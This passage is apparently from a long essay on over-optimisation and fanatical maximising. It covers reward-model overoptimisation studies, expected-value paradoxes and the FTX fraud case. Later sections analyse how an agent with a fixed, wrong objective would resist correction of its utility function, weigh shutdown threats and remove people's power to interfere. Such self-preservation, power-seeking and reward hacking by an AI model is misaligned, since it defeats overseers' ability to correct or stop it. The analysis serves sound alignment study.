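With ten plans, the second agent does better, because it almost never meets a blunder. With 1,000, it has a 63 per cent chance of meeting at least one. With 10,000, it is almost certain to choose a blunder, so it does about as well as it would by choosing at random.

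Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for errors that are independent of true value. They consider what happens as an agent keeps raising the minimum score it accepts. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, the agent ends up with options no better than average in expectation. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and there is no limit to how good an option can be, the expected true value rises without limit.

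*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes weak Goodhart, where further selection is useless, from strong Goodhart, where it does harm. From one unfavourable case, the paper derives a rule of thumb for how selective an agent can safely be. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the agent should select no more narrowly than roughly the top half of the options. A correlation of 0.99 allows it to select the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent requires 0.99995. The rule is too strict for some other cases. In one example where both the true values and the errors are heavy-tailed, the rule limits the agent to about the top one in 256 options, but harm begins only at about the top one in four million.

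In the blunder example, the worst the agent can expect is an average option. It can expect worse only if the errors are linked to the true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and expected true value then falls without limit as the agent selects harder. They also simulate a system that recommends content to a user. The designers' measure underestimates how easily the user gets hooked, but its correlation with true satisfaction is still 0.8. Of 100,000 versions of the system, the one that scores highest on the measure gives a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available gives 56,539. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption of independence, and in one of its examples true value falls faster when the errors have lighter tails, so the weight of the tails alone does not determine how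 harmful selection is.

There is some reason to expect moral errors to have heavy tails, though nobody has measured them. A mistake about whether some large group of beings matters can multiply a plan's score by thousands, while misestimating the cost of a vaccine changes it by a modest percentage.

### Measurements in trained AI systems

AI developers can measure over-optimisation directly, because they can set up a case in which they know the true objective. They often train a language model, a program that produces text, to give answers that people like. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so they train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, so that score serves as its working objective.

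Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, optimised answers against the proxies and watched what happened to the gold score. They used two methods. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the language model itself. The gold score followed these curves:

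- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. The constant α sets how fast the score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), falls to zero at d = α/β, and becomes a growing loss beyond that. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

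Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model started out better but peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. Gao and colleagues prove that the gold score would have kept rising if the proxy's errors had been independent bell-curve noise, so something else must explain the fall. They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

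Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but later work has found similar limits. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether fresh feedback solves the problem. The researchers ran four rounds, each time collecting new preferences about the latest answers and retraining the proxy. Over-optimisation shrank, most of all when they kept the data from every round, but a little remained after the fourth round with every method they tried. For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds. Language models that continued from an earlier round's training often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, while those that started afresh each round were safer but had less room to improve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in methods that train on people's preferences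 without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to the 2022 experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, against 6 billion in the original, and their largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes log M, more optimisation does not increase the achievable gain and risks over-optimising. More data increases it very slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the possible gain by only about 41 per cent. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to choosing among random draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons, which is close to Smith and Winkler's original problem.

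Optimising a faulty proxy can make true reward rise and then fall, but other patterns also occur. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work in which true reward rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers, depending on the conditions. It also describes an experiment in which changing a system's instructions raised the score for its explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system had learned to copy the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

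### Moral reasoning and shocking plans

The optimiser's curse applies to any person or program that ranks options by imperfect estimates. The measured curves don't transfer in the same way, because their constants are specific to particular programs and the "true" score was itself the output of another program. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. Ethics has no program that supplies true scores, so nobody can plot the point at which following a moral theory starts to do harm.

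People also compare far fewer options than a computer does, which protects them to some extent. In Marklund and colleagues' model of catastrophe, simple or random behaviour is safe and only a very capable agent causes disaster, while an agent with the right intermediate level of ability does a lot of good. But a movement that systematically looks for the highest-scoring cause gives up some of this protection, as does a philosopher who follows a theory far beyond the ordinary cases that made it convincing.

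An unusually high score should arouse suspicion. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is outstanding, and that an evaluator gives very high scores to 95 per cent of the outstanding plans and, by mistake, to 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 plans, 95 outstanding ones and 999 others will get a very high score, so a plan with such a score has only about a 9 per cent chance of being outstanding.

If the plan is also shocking, the chance that it is outstanding may be lower still. If half of the outstanding plans shock people and 90 per cent of the mistaken ones do, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Most of the doubt comes from the rarity of outstanding plans, and the shock adds a little. It would add nothing if outstanding plans were as likely to shock people as mistaken ones.

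Moral reformers' plans have often shocked people. A Roman who proposed to abolish slavery would have appalled most of his fellow citizens. If Williams is right that nearly every society has serious blind spots, some of the best plans at any time will be shocking because they attack one. The Bayesian correction can undervalue such plans. A Roman who relied on respectable opinion to judge how good such plans usually are would have marked abolition down for conflicting with the error it was meant to correct. A firm rule against shocking plans would have blocked it altogether.

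Reformers can overcome some of this doubt with independent evidence. Under the correction used earlier, a single estimate with an error of 2 keeps a fifth of its score. The average of 16 independent estimates of that quality has an error of 0.5 and keeps four-fifths. If people who start from different moral views all arrive at the same shocking conclusion, that is much stronger evidence than one high score. An agent that repeats its calculation 16 times with the same utility function gains no independent evidence, because any mistake in the function is in all 16 results.

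## Objectives that give too much weight to enormous stakes

An agent can count the right goods, estimate them accurately and still choose badly if its utility function gives the wrong value to very large amounts. A function that works well for everyday choices may lead the agent to risk everything once the possible gain is big enough.

### Double or nothing

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen described a bet of this kind to Sam Bankman-Fried, then the billionaire head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The bet offered a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth would appear somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything would disappear. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

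Suppose utility is proportional to the number of Earths, and the world is worth 1 today. Playing one round has an expected utility of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, which is more than 1, so the agent plays. The same calculation favours playing again after every win, so it does.

| Rounds | Expected value | Chance that anything is left | Earths after winning every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
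| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.22 times the starting value, but all of it comes from the roughly 1 in 840 chance that the agent wins every round. Each decision to continue raises the expected value, yet an agent that never stops is certain to end up with nothing.

An agent with a logarithmic utility function refuses the first round, because doubling the world adds ln 2, or 0.69, while losing it subtracts an infinite amount. The agent would accept only if a loss left at least 49 per cent of the world intact. If it could choose how much to stake at these odds, it would risk 2 per cent of what it had.

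*Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reprints an exchange in which Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a follower of Bentham should be risk-neutral about social welfare, meaning indifferent between a gamble and receiving its average result for certain. Bankman-Fried answered yes, "that I feel very strongly about". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he accepted one consequence, that people who want to help the world will be overrepresented among the most successful and perhaps also among the least successful.

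There is a reasonable argument for risk neutrality in charity. People who spend money on themselves soon run out of useful things to buy, so a second billion is worth much less to them than the first. A donor to the world's poorest people runs out much more slowly, because the donation is small compared with the need. But this argument supports risk neutrality only for amounts that are small compared with the problem, and Cowen's bet stakes the whole world. Bankman-Fried first questioned whether a second Earth would really double the value, since people from the first might eventually have settled it anyway. He asked Cowen to assume that the two Earths could not interact.

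*The train to crazy town*, an essay on where utilitarian reasoning leads, describes the philosopher Thomas Hurka's version of the bet, in which winning doubles total utility. An expected-utility maximiser can't refuse this version by appealing to the curve of its utility function, because that curve already determines what counts as doubling utility. The maximiser can only deny that a second Earth would double utility.

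### The St Petersburg problem

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays 2ⁿ ducats, so each possible ending adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 ducat to the expected payout. There are infinitely many possible endings, so the expected payout is infinite. An agent whose utility is linear in money would pay any finite price to play, even though it would win 4 ducats or less three times in four.

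Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility as the solution. For a player with no other money, the game's expected utility is then 2 ln 2, the utility of 4 ducats. But if the prizes grow faster, as e², e⁴, e⁸ and so on, each possible ending adds 1 to the expected logarithmic utility, which is therefore infinite. A game like this exists for any utility function without an upper limit.

If utility has no ceiling, then for any certain good and any chance above zero, some prize is large enough to give the gamble a higher expected utility. This is expected-value fanaticism, and it doesn't require an infinite game. An agent that maximises expected lives saved would give up saving 1,000 lives for certain to take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10¹⁵. An agent with logarithmic utility is also fanatical about gains, although the prizes must be far larger. It is fanatical about losses too,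 because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so it would turn down any prize to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything.

Good estimates of probability remove some of these cases. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. A larger promise is less believable. If the probability that the stranger will keep the promise falls faster than the reward grows, the stranger gains nothing by promising more. Better estimates don't help when the chance is fixed, as in Cowen's bet.

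### Arguments for accepting fanaticism

One argument for fanaticism uses a series of small steps. Suppose an agent can save one life for certain. It would be reasonable to swap this for a 99 per cent chance of saving ten, and to keep making similar swaps, each time cutting the chance by a hundredth of its current value and multiplying the number of lives by ten. After 1,000 swaps, the agent has given up a certain rescue for about a 1 in 23,000 chance of saving 10^1000 lives, and more swaps can make the chance as small as anyone likes. To avoid this, the agent must either hold that at some point no increase in the number of lives saved, however large, makes up for a slightly smaller chance, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

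Another argument for taking long shots considers many people facing the same choice. Suppose each of ten million people can either save one life for certain or take an independent one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million. If they all choose the certain rescue, they save ten million lives. If they all gamble, there is a 99.95 per cent chance that they save at least twice as many. This is a strong reason to take long shots that many people can attempt independently, but it doesn't support a single bet on which everything depends.

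*The train to crazy town* draws a more general dilemma from a 1996 article by Cowen. Suppose option A is far better than option B in every respect except possibly utility, and we keep adding utility to B. Either B eventually becomes the better option, however bad it is otherwise, or each addition counts for less and less, until further additions count for almost nothing. The dilemma applies to any theory that counts utility and can compare every pair of options. The essay argues that effective altruists can't comfortably accept that additions count for less and less, because attention to scale is central to their movement. It favours the view that some options can't be compared, which leaves the agent to use judgment where the formula gives no answer.

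The essay rejects fading too quickly. A utility curve can be almost straight over every amount that a government or charity will ever affect and level off only far beyond that range, so scale would still matter in every ordinary choice.

### The price of a ceiling

A ceiling on utility prevents fanaticism about gains, and a floor prevents fanaticism about losses. Suppose a world with n billion good lives has utility n/(n + 10), which never reaches 1. An agent maximising this function's expected value takes Cowen's bet only if the world has fewer than about 200 million good lives.

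The agent is extremely cautious once the world is good enough. A guaranteed thousand billion good lives scores 0.9901, while a 99 per cent chance of any larger number scores below 0.99, so the agent refuses the gamble. According to the argument from small steps, somebody would have to make this refusal.

The ceiling also makes choices depend on people whom nobody can affect. Suppose an agent can add 10 billion good lives for certain or take a 60 per cent chance of adding 30 billion. If no other good lives have ever existed, the certain option scores 0.50 and the gamble 0.45. If 90 billion people lived good lives in the past, the certain option scores 0.909 and the gamble 0.914. A discovery about ancient history could therefore change which option is right, which cannot happen when utility rises in a straight line with the number of good lives.

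Someone also has to decide how high to set the ceiling, and the theory gives little guidance. If the ceiling is too low, the agent neglects real goods, and if it is too high, the agent behaves almost like a fanatic.

### The price of ignoring tiny probabilities

An agent could instead keep its utility function and ignore any outcome less likely than, say, one in a million. But its choices then depend on how it describes the outcomes. Suppose a machine will kill one of ten million people, chosen at random. If the agent treats each person's death as a separate outcome, each has a one in ten million chance, so it ignores them all, even though somebody is certain to die. If it describes the outcome as "one person dies", it counts the death in full.

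Small risks also add up. If ten million people each ignore a one-in-two-million chance of killing a stranger, five strangers die on average. Small chances to do good add up too. A donor might reduce a 1 per cent risk of human extinction by only one part in a billion. If every such donor followed a rule that ignores changes this small, they would all do nothing, even if together they could remove most of the risk.

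### Pinker on utopia

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that utopian ideologies invite genocide partly because they "set up a pernicious utilitarian calculus". Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Pinker raises the number saved to a hundred million, then a billion, then infinitely many, since everyone in a utopia is happy forever. He writes of the people sacrificed for this infinite good, "A few million can seem like a pretty good bargain." Salon's *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about “longtermism”* quotes the passage and applies it to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

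If utopia's value is literally infinite, it does not justify killing the few million. Sparing them also has infinite expected value, as long as it leaves any chance of reaching utopia another way. The formula gives both acts the same score, so it provides no reason to prefer either.

A large finite value is more dangerous. If utopia is worth a trillion lives, killing five million people scores higher whenever it raises the chance of utopia by more than five in a million. Even if utopia is worth only 80 billion lives, about ten times the present population, a rise of about six in 100,000 is enough.

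The planner's probabilities are much harder to defend. Nobody can measure a change of five in a million in the chance of a perfect society, or be confident that mass killing would raise that chance. The killing could easily lower it, by starting a war or putting killers in charge. Because the planner multiplies the estimate by a trillion, an error of one in 100,000 changes the score by ten million lives. A planner who compares many such schemes will also tend to choose one whose chances he has overestimated (the optimiser's curse).

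Olle Häggström gives an example in which the probability is fixed in advance. The head of the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The president must decide whether to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Germany has about 83 million people, so the attack would save more lives in expectation if the weapon would prevent more than 83 trillion future lives.

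The president could reply that a nuclear attack would itself raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. That is probably true, but a critic can change the example so that the killing has no side effects. Anyone who still refuses to kill must deny either that the future is worth so much or that we should always choose the option with the highest score. The willingness to accept any harm comes from putting no limit on the future's value, and a real planner's confidence would come mostly from bad probability estimates. Maximising makes both errors more dangerous, because it leaves no separate rule against killing millions of people.

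### FTX and the customers' money

Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, which held customers' deposits, and Alameda Research, a trading firm. The appeal court's opinion in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026) describes the evidence at his trial. FTX's chief technology officer, Gary Wang, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had built special privileges into the exchange's code, which gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit. When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022, Alameda's lenders recalled some of their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay lenders with customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. He also spent customers' money on investments, political donations, property and a lavish lifestyle, while assuring the public that their deposits were safe. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits.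 FTX couldn't pay them and filed for bankruptcy.

In 2023 a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan found that customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

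The appeal court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction, sentence and forfeiture on 12 June 2026, and on 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reported that the government's response was due on 16 November and that, in late October, the court's docket listed no date for deciding whether to hear the case. McKay's *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please* (2026) reports that Bankman-Fried has also applied for a presidential pardon and still says he is innocent.

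Some of the investments later did very well. By mid-2026 FTX's bankruptcy estate had scheduled enough payments to bring the total to 105 per cent of customers' allowed claims, but it valued those claims at November 2022 prices, so customers missed the later rise. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the court should have let him show the jury that his investments were sound. Parker answered that he defrauded customers "as soon as" he transferred their money, however strongly he believed he would return it. White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* quotes Kaplan at the sentencing, comparing him to a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas and wins. The later gains don't show that the bet was wise, and the customers had never agreed to it.

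### Did moral theory move him?

There is good evidence that Bankman-Fried thought in expected values. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), Ellison testified that he had told her he would flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as heads would make it twice as good. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reported that his own lawyer, Marc Mukasey, told the court that Bankman-Fried "makes decisions with math in his head" and had wanted to do the most good in the world. The prosecutor replied that such a man would do it again if he thought the mathematics justified it. Kaplan agreed that Bankman-Fried had been "betting on expected value", and said he had weighed the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains.

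It is less clear what Bankman-Fried was trying to maximise. Fortune (2024) reported that Kaplan rejected the claim of altruism and said Bankman-Fried had wanted political influence. Bankman-Fried had spent more than $93 million on political donations and once put his chance of becoming president at 5 per cent. Mukasey's account is only weak evidence of altruism, since Mukasey was asking for a shorter sentence.

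Salon's essay argues that longtermism, to which Bankman-Fried had said he had an "all-in commitment", may have led him to think that a little fraud was acceptable for a greater good. But the essay offers no evidence of what he was thinking when he moved the money. His public statements of principle are unreliable, since he told the journalist Kelsey Piper after the collapse that his support for regulation had been "just PR".

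Bankman-Fried has never said that he sacrificed customers for a greater good. He testified that he believed Alameda's assets exceeded its debts, and that his biggest mistake was not having a risk management team. If his testimony were true, his error would have been about facts. But the jury convicted him, and Kaplan found that he had lied about when he learned that Alameda was spending customers' deposits.

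It is also doubtful that his stated theory justified the fraud. Suppose he had staked $8 billion of customers' money on a 51 per cent chance of doubling it, with the winnings going to charity, and that he valued a dollar for charity and a dollar lost by a customer equally. The expected gain would be only $0.16 billion. If losing did a further $0.33 billion of harm, through ruined businesses or damage to the causes he supported, even a utilitarian who counted every extra dollar as equally valuable should have refused. The evidence does not show that he faced these odds, but when the expected gain is this small relative to the stake, leaving out a modest harm can reverse the answer.

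The case is therefore better evidence about his decision procedure than about his moral theory. Someone who wanted only money and power could have made the same calculations, and people with no moral theory also use other people's money to cover their losses.

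## Why a maximiser gets no warning that its objective is wrong

A mistake in the utility function is harder to notice than a failed gamble, because the agent measures its results with the same function. When a gamble fails, as Bankman-Fried's did, even the gambler can see that something has gone wrong.

### One cycle of the calculation

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a formal agent that repeatedly chooses an action, receives an observation from the world, and adds both to its history. Its beliefs give the probability of each observation, given the history and a possible next action. Its utility function assigns a number to each history. The agent acts to maximise the expected value of u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where u₁, u₂, u₃, … are the utilities of successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and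 1.

The agent from the two-good example counts only x and starts with 10 units of x and 90 of y. It now has a method that, on each attempt, either converts ten units of y into ten of x or changes nothing. The agent gives a 60 per cent chance that the method is reliable and works nine times in ten, and a 40 per cent chance that it is poor and works three times in ten.

The agent first predicts that the method has a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 chance of success, so trying it gives an expected score of 16.6, against 10 for doing nothing. It tries the method and observes that x has risen to 20 and y has fallen to 80. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the method is reliable from 60 per cent to 0.54/0.66, or about 82 per cent, and tries again.

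This cycle changes only probabilities and quantities of goods. The agent still counts x and not y, because Bayes' rule updates its beliefs but not its utility function. The fifth success raises x from 50 to 60, so the agent's score keeps rising as true value starts to fall. The agent sees that y has fallen to 40, but uses this only to work out how much y it has left to convert.

A false belief about how to increase x would eventually show up, because the agent would get less x than it expected. A wrong utility function causes no such surprise, because it makes no prediction about the world that an observation could contradict. The agent's forecasts are good and its score keeps rising all the way to x = 100. A designer can build an agent that treats the right objective as unknown and learns about it, but this adds a step that ordinary expected-utility maximisation lacks.

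### Why the agent refuses correction

Suppose someone notices the problem and offers to replace the agent's objective with the true one, √x + √y. The agent expects to end with 100 units of x if it keeps its current objective, but only 50 if it accepts the offer, because its future self would divide the budget equally. It judges both outcomes by its current objective, so it refuses. By the true objective, accepting is worth 14.14 and refusing is worth 10, but the agent doesn't use that objective to decide whether to adopt it. It would even give up nearly 50 units of its budget to prevent the change, since it would still end with more than 50 units of x.

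The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the argument its general form in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which described several tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers counteracted them. One is a tendency to preserve its utility function, because a system is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions share that goal. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, after which it works against everything it used to want. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess-playing robot would resist even a change that made it value checkers as well as chess, because it would then play less chess. The robot values only chess, so it is in the same position as the agent that counts only x.

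Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity and limits it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent will readily change a subgoal when it learns of a better way to achieve its final goals. Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might take on the goal of keeping its promises so that others will deal with it, drop part of its utility function that takes too much space to store, or change its goals to suit someone who has preferences about them. Each of these changes serves the agent's existing objective, so they don't help if that objective is wrong. An agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become more compassionate, is a more promising exception. It could welcome correction, but only in the direction that this wish favours.

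Threats can also make the agent adopt the true objective, though they teach it nothing about the value of y. If someone will otherwise switch it off at x = 10, it prefers to adopt the true objective and get 50. If the threat is uncertain, resisting is worth 100 when the agent gets away with it and 10 when it doesn't, so it gives in once it thinks the chance of being switched off is above about 56 per cent.

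Everitt and colleagues show that the general argument depends on two conditions. The agent must foresee how a change in its utility function would alter its later behaviour, and it must judge that future by its current function. They compare three agents:

- One doesn't foresee the effect on its behaviour. It is indifferent to changing its function and may do so by accident.
- Another judges each future moment by whatever function it will have then. It has an incentive to adopt a function that gives every outcome the highest score. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it do exactly this, and no longer needs to win.
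- The third meets both conditions and keeps its goal.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concluded that an agent of the third kind will not choose to modify its utility function. Everitt and colleagues later proved the stronger result that every optimal plan for such an agent leads only to changes that are harmless by its original function. They add that if the designers specified that function wrongly and want to change it, the agent "will resist such changes". If the designers arrange for the function to change as the agent learns, the agent will want to stop the learning.

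*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to pursue any goal it has. A critic in an online discussion of the same title replies with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will forget the project overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she no longer has the goal on the second day, so she isn't failing to pursue it then. But the critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing to end up without one.

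The critic is right about expected-utility maximisers of the kind described here. Their utility functions score the whole future, so a wall left unpainted on the second day lowers the score on the first day. Southan and his co-authors may still be right about agents with looser goals. Southan says in the discussion that their article doesn't rule out other reasons an agent might protect its objective.

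Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is sceptical of much of Bostrom's case for catastrophe but agrees with him that instrumental rationality would bias an agent towards preserving its desires, even if those desires were picked at random. This bias doesn't guarantee that the agent will preserve them, and Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, warns against inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would help the agent achieve its goals.

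### Removing other people's power to interfere

The agent has the same reason to act against anyone who might stop it. Suppose people who care about y have a 20 per cent chance of forcing it to stop at x = 50. Its expected score is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. If removing their power to interfere would lower its final score by 5, it would end with 95, so it would remove that power. More generally, it will do so whenever the loss is less than 50 times their chance of success. It needn't feel any hostility, and it would treat a flood that threatened x in the same way.

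Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, connects this behaviour with moral certainty. He argues that agents who aren't sure what is right are much more likely to tolerate other people's freedom to act than agents who are sure how events should unfold, and he states this as two conjectures.

The totalitarian convergence conjecture is that powerful agents will try to disable or disempower other agents "in all or almost all cases" if their objective meets three conditions. It must be mathematically certain, so that the agent has no doubt about how to rank outcomes. It must also rise with whatever it measures and be open-ended, so that no amount is ever enough. The word "almost" allows for an objective finely tuned to preserve all other agents, though Eckersley isn't sure such tuning is possible. Bostrom thinks even limited goals can have no natural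 stopping point. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to recheck that it had made them correctly. Eckersley expects that designers could easily prevent this, for instance by slightly penalising each further action.

The pluralistic non-convergence conjecture is the converse claim that powerful agents with mathematically uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

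Eckersley offers no proof or experiment for either conjecture. His theorems are about how much uncertainty follows from conflicts between ethical principles. The arithmetic above supports the first conjecture when removing opponents takes few resources and they do nothing useful for the agent. If they also produced 15 units of x for the agent, it would lose more by disabling them than the 10 it would gain, so it would leave them alone. An agent powerful enough to replace their work would not have this reason to spare them.

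The second conjecture is also doubtful. An agent might be unsure whether paperclips or staples matter and still find that people are in the way of both. Eckersley's exception for threats to a wide range of objectives may cover this case, but then the conjecture gives people little protection. The agent's uncertainty helps people only if at least one of the objectives it takes seriously includes their freedom or welfare.

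Eckersley also suggests that totalitarian movements have often been built on professed moral certainty. Even if they all were, it wouldn't follow that certainty usually leads to totalitarianism, since plenty of people are certain their morals are correct and never try to silence anybody.

### People can doubt their own principles

Unlike the formal agent, a person who believes that only x matters may feel horror at a world without y, and can treat that horror as a reason to doubt the belief. They may also listen when other people protest. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Some people even choose to change them. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

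The philosopher John Rawls turned this habit of self-correction into a method, which he called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. An inquirer starts with her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain. She looks for principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other until they agree. In the "wide" version she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and what fields such as psychology and economics imply about them.

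The principle that only x matters implies that the best division is 100 units of x and no y. If an inquirer calmly judges this division worse than the present state, she has a reason to give up the principle. Her judgment is evidence about the utility function, and the formal agent has no way to use such evidence.

But the judgments may be wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can meet all of Rawls's conditions and still be confident in a gross mistake. Many Romans, for example, could have reached a comfortable equilibrium that included slavery. Rawls also let inquirers discard judgments they had little confidence in, and these may be the ones they most need. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint attraction to equality. If he discards it because it is faint, he loses a doubt that might have corrected him.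 For reasons like this, *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* drops the requirement of confidence.

The same work quotes Rawls's remark that someone who finds a theory appealing may revise his judgments to conform to it. A utilitarian who is horrified by what the theory recommends can dismiss the horror as prejudice, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Sometimes this is the right choice, since reformers have had to overcome their own revulsion as well as other people's. But a person who always sides with the theory gets no more warning that it is wrong than the formal agent does.

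### Rules can be wrong without warning

Rule-followers have this problem too. Someone who lives by the rule "obey the law" checks each act against the law, so if the law permits slavery, owning a slave passes the check. A theorist can also describe a strict rule-follower as a maximiser. Everitt and colleagues note that, in the standard model, any way of behaving is optimal for some utility function, namely one that gives full utility to an act that fits the pattern and none to an act that doesn't.

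The objection is correct, so a lack of warning is no reason to prefer rules. But a mistaken rule often does less damage than a mistaken open-ended objective. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that she must never lie, even to save a life. She will do harm if a murderer asks her where his victim is hiding. But her rule covers only her own lies. It gives her no reason to silence other liars, or to refuse a conversation that might make her less strict next year. Someone who wants to minimise the number of lies in the world has a reason to do both.

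Some rules are more aggressive. A person who follows the rule "punish every heretic" will attack other people, just as a maximiser might. A rule can also lead to the same outcome as maximising, but more slowly. If a rule required an agent to convert one unit of y into x each year, the agent would start to reduce true value after 40 years and push it below its starting level after 80. The agent would get no warning from its rule at either point, but other people would have decades to notice and object, and the rule would give the agent no reason to stop them.

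### A utility function as a description

Another objection is that nobody has a utility function in the sense the argument requires. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One axiom rules out cycles. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. On this view, the function only summarises the preferences. If a person comes to care about y, a different function describes her from then on, and the old one was not something inside her that could resist the change.

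Participants in the online debate *Against utility functions* disagree about how much the theorem establishes. One defender says that any consistent preferences that respect probability must have this structure. Critics answer that the theorem assumes too much, for example that agents know their probabilities with perfect precision, and that intelligent people keep violating the axioms even after someone shows them how their choices do so. The post that began the debate raises a more practical concern about people who think they know their utility function and then say they ought to do bizarre things, or actually do them.

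The objection defeats any argument that derives the danger from the theorem alone. If every pattern of behaviour is optimal for some utility function, then so is a lifetime of changing one's mind, and we can't tell whether an agent will accept correction just from the fact that it has such a function. The danger is confined to agents that hold an explicit objective fixed and consult it when they choose, such as a program with a built-in score, a ministry with a production target, or a person who has decided that only happiness counts.

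The axioms don't protect these agents from error, because the axioms require only that preferences be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* discusses a madman whose attitudes would be coherent if he intended to press a button, although on some theories he ought not to intend this. An agent that always prefers more x to less is consistent even if it uses up all of y.

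### How an ideology explains protest away

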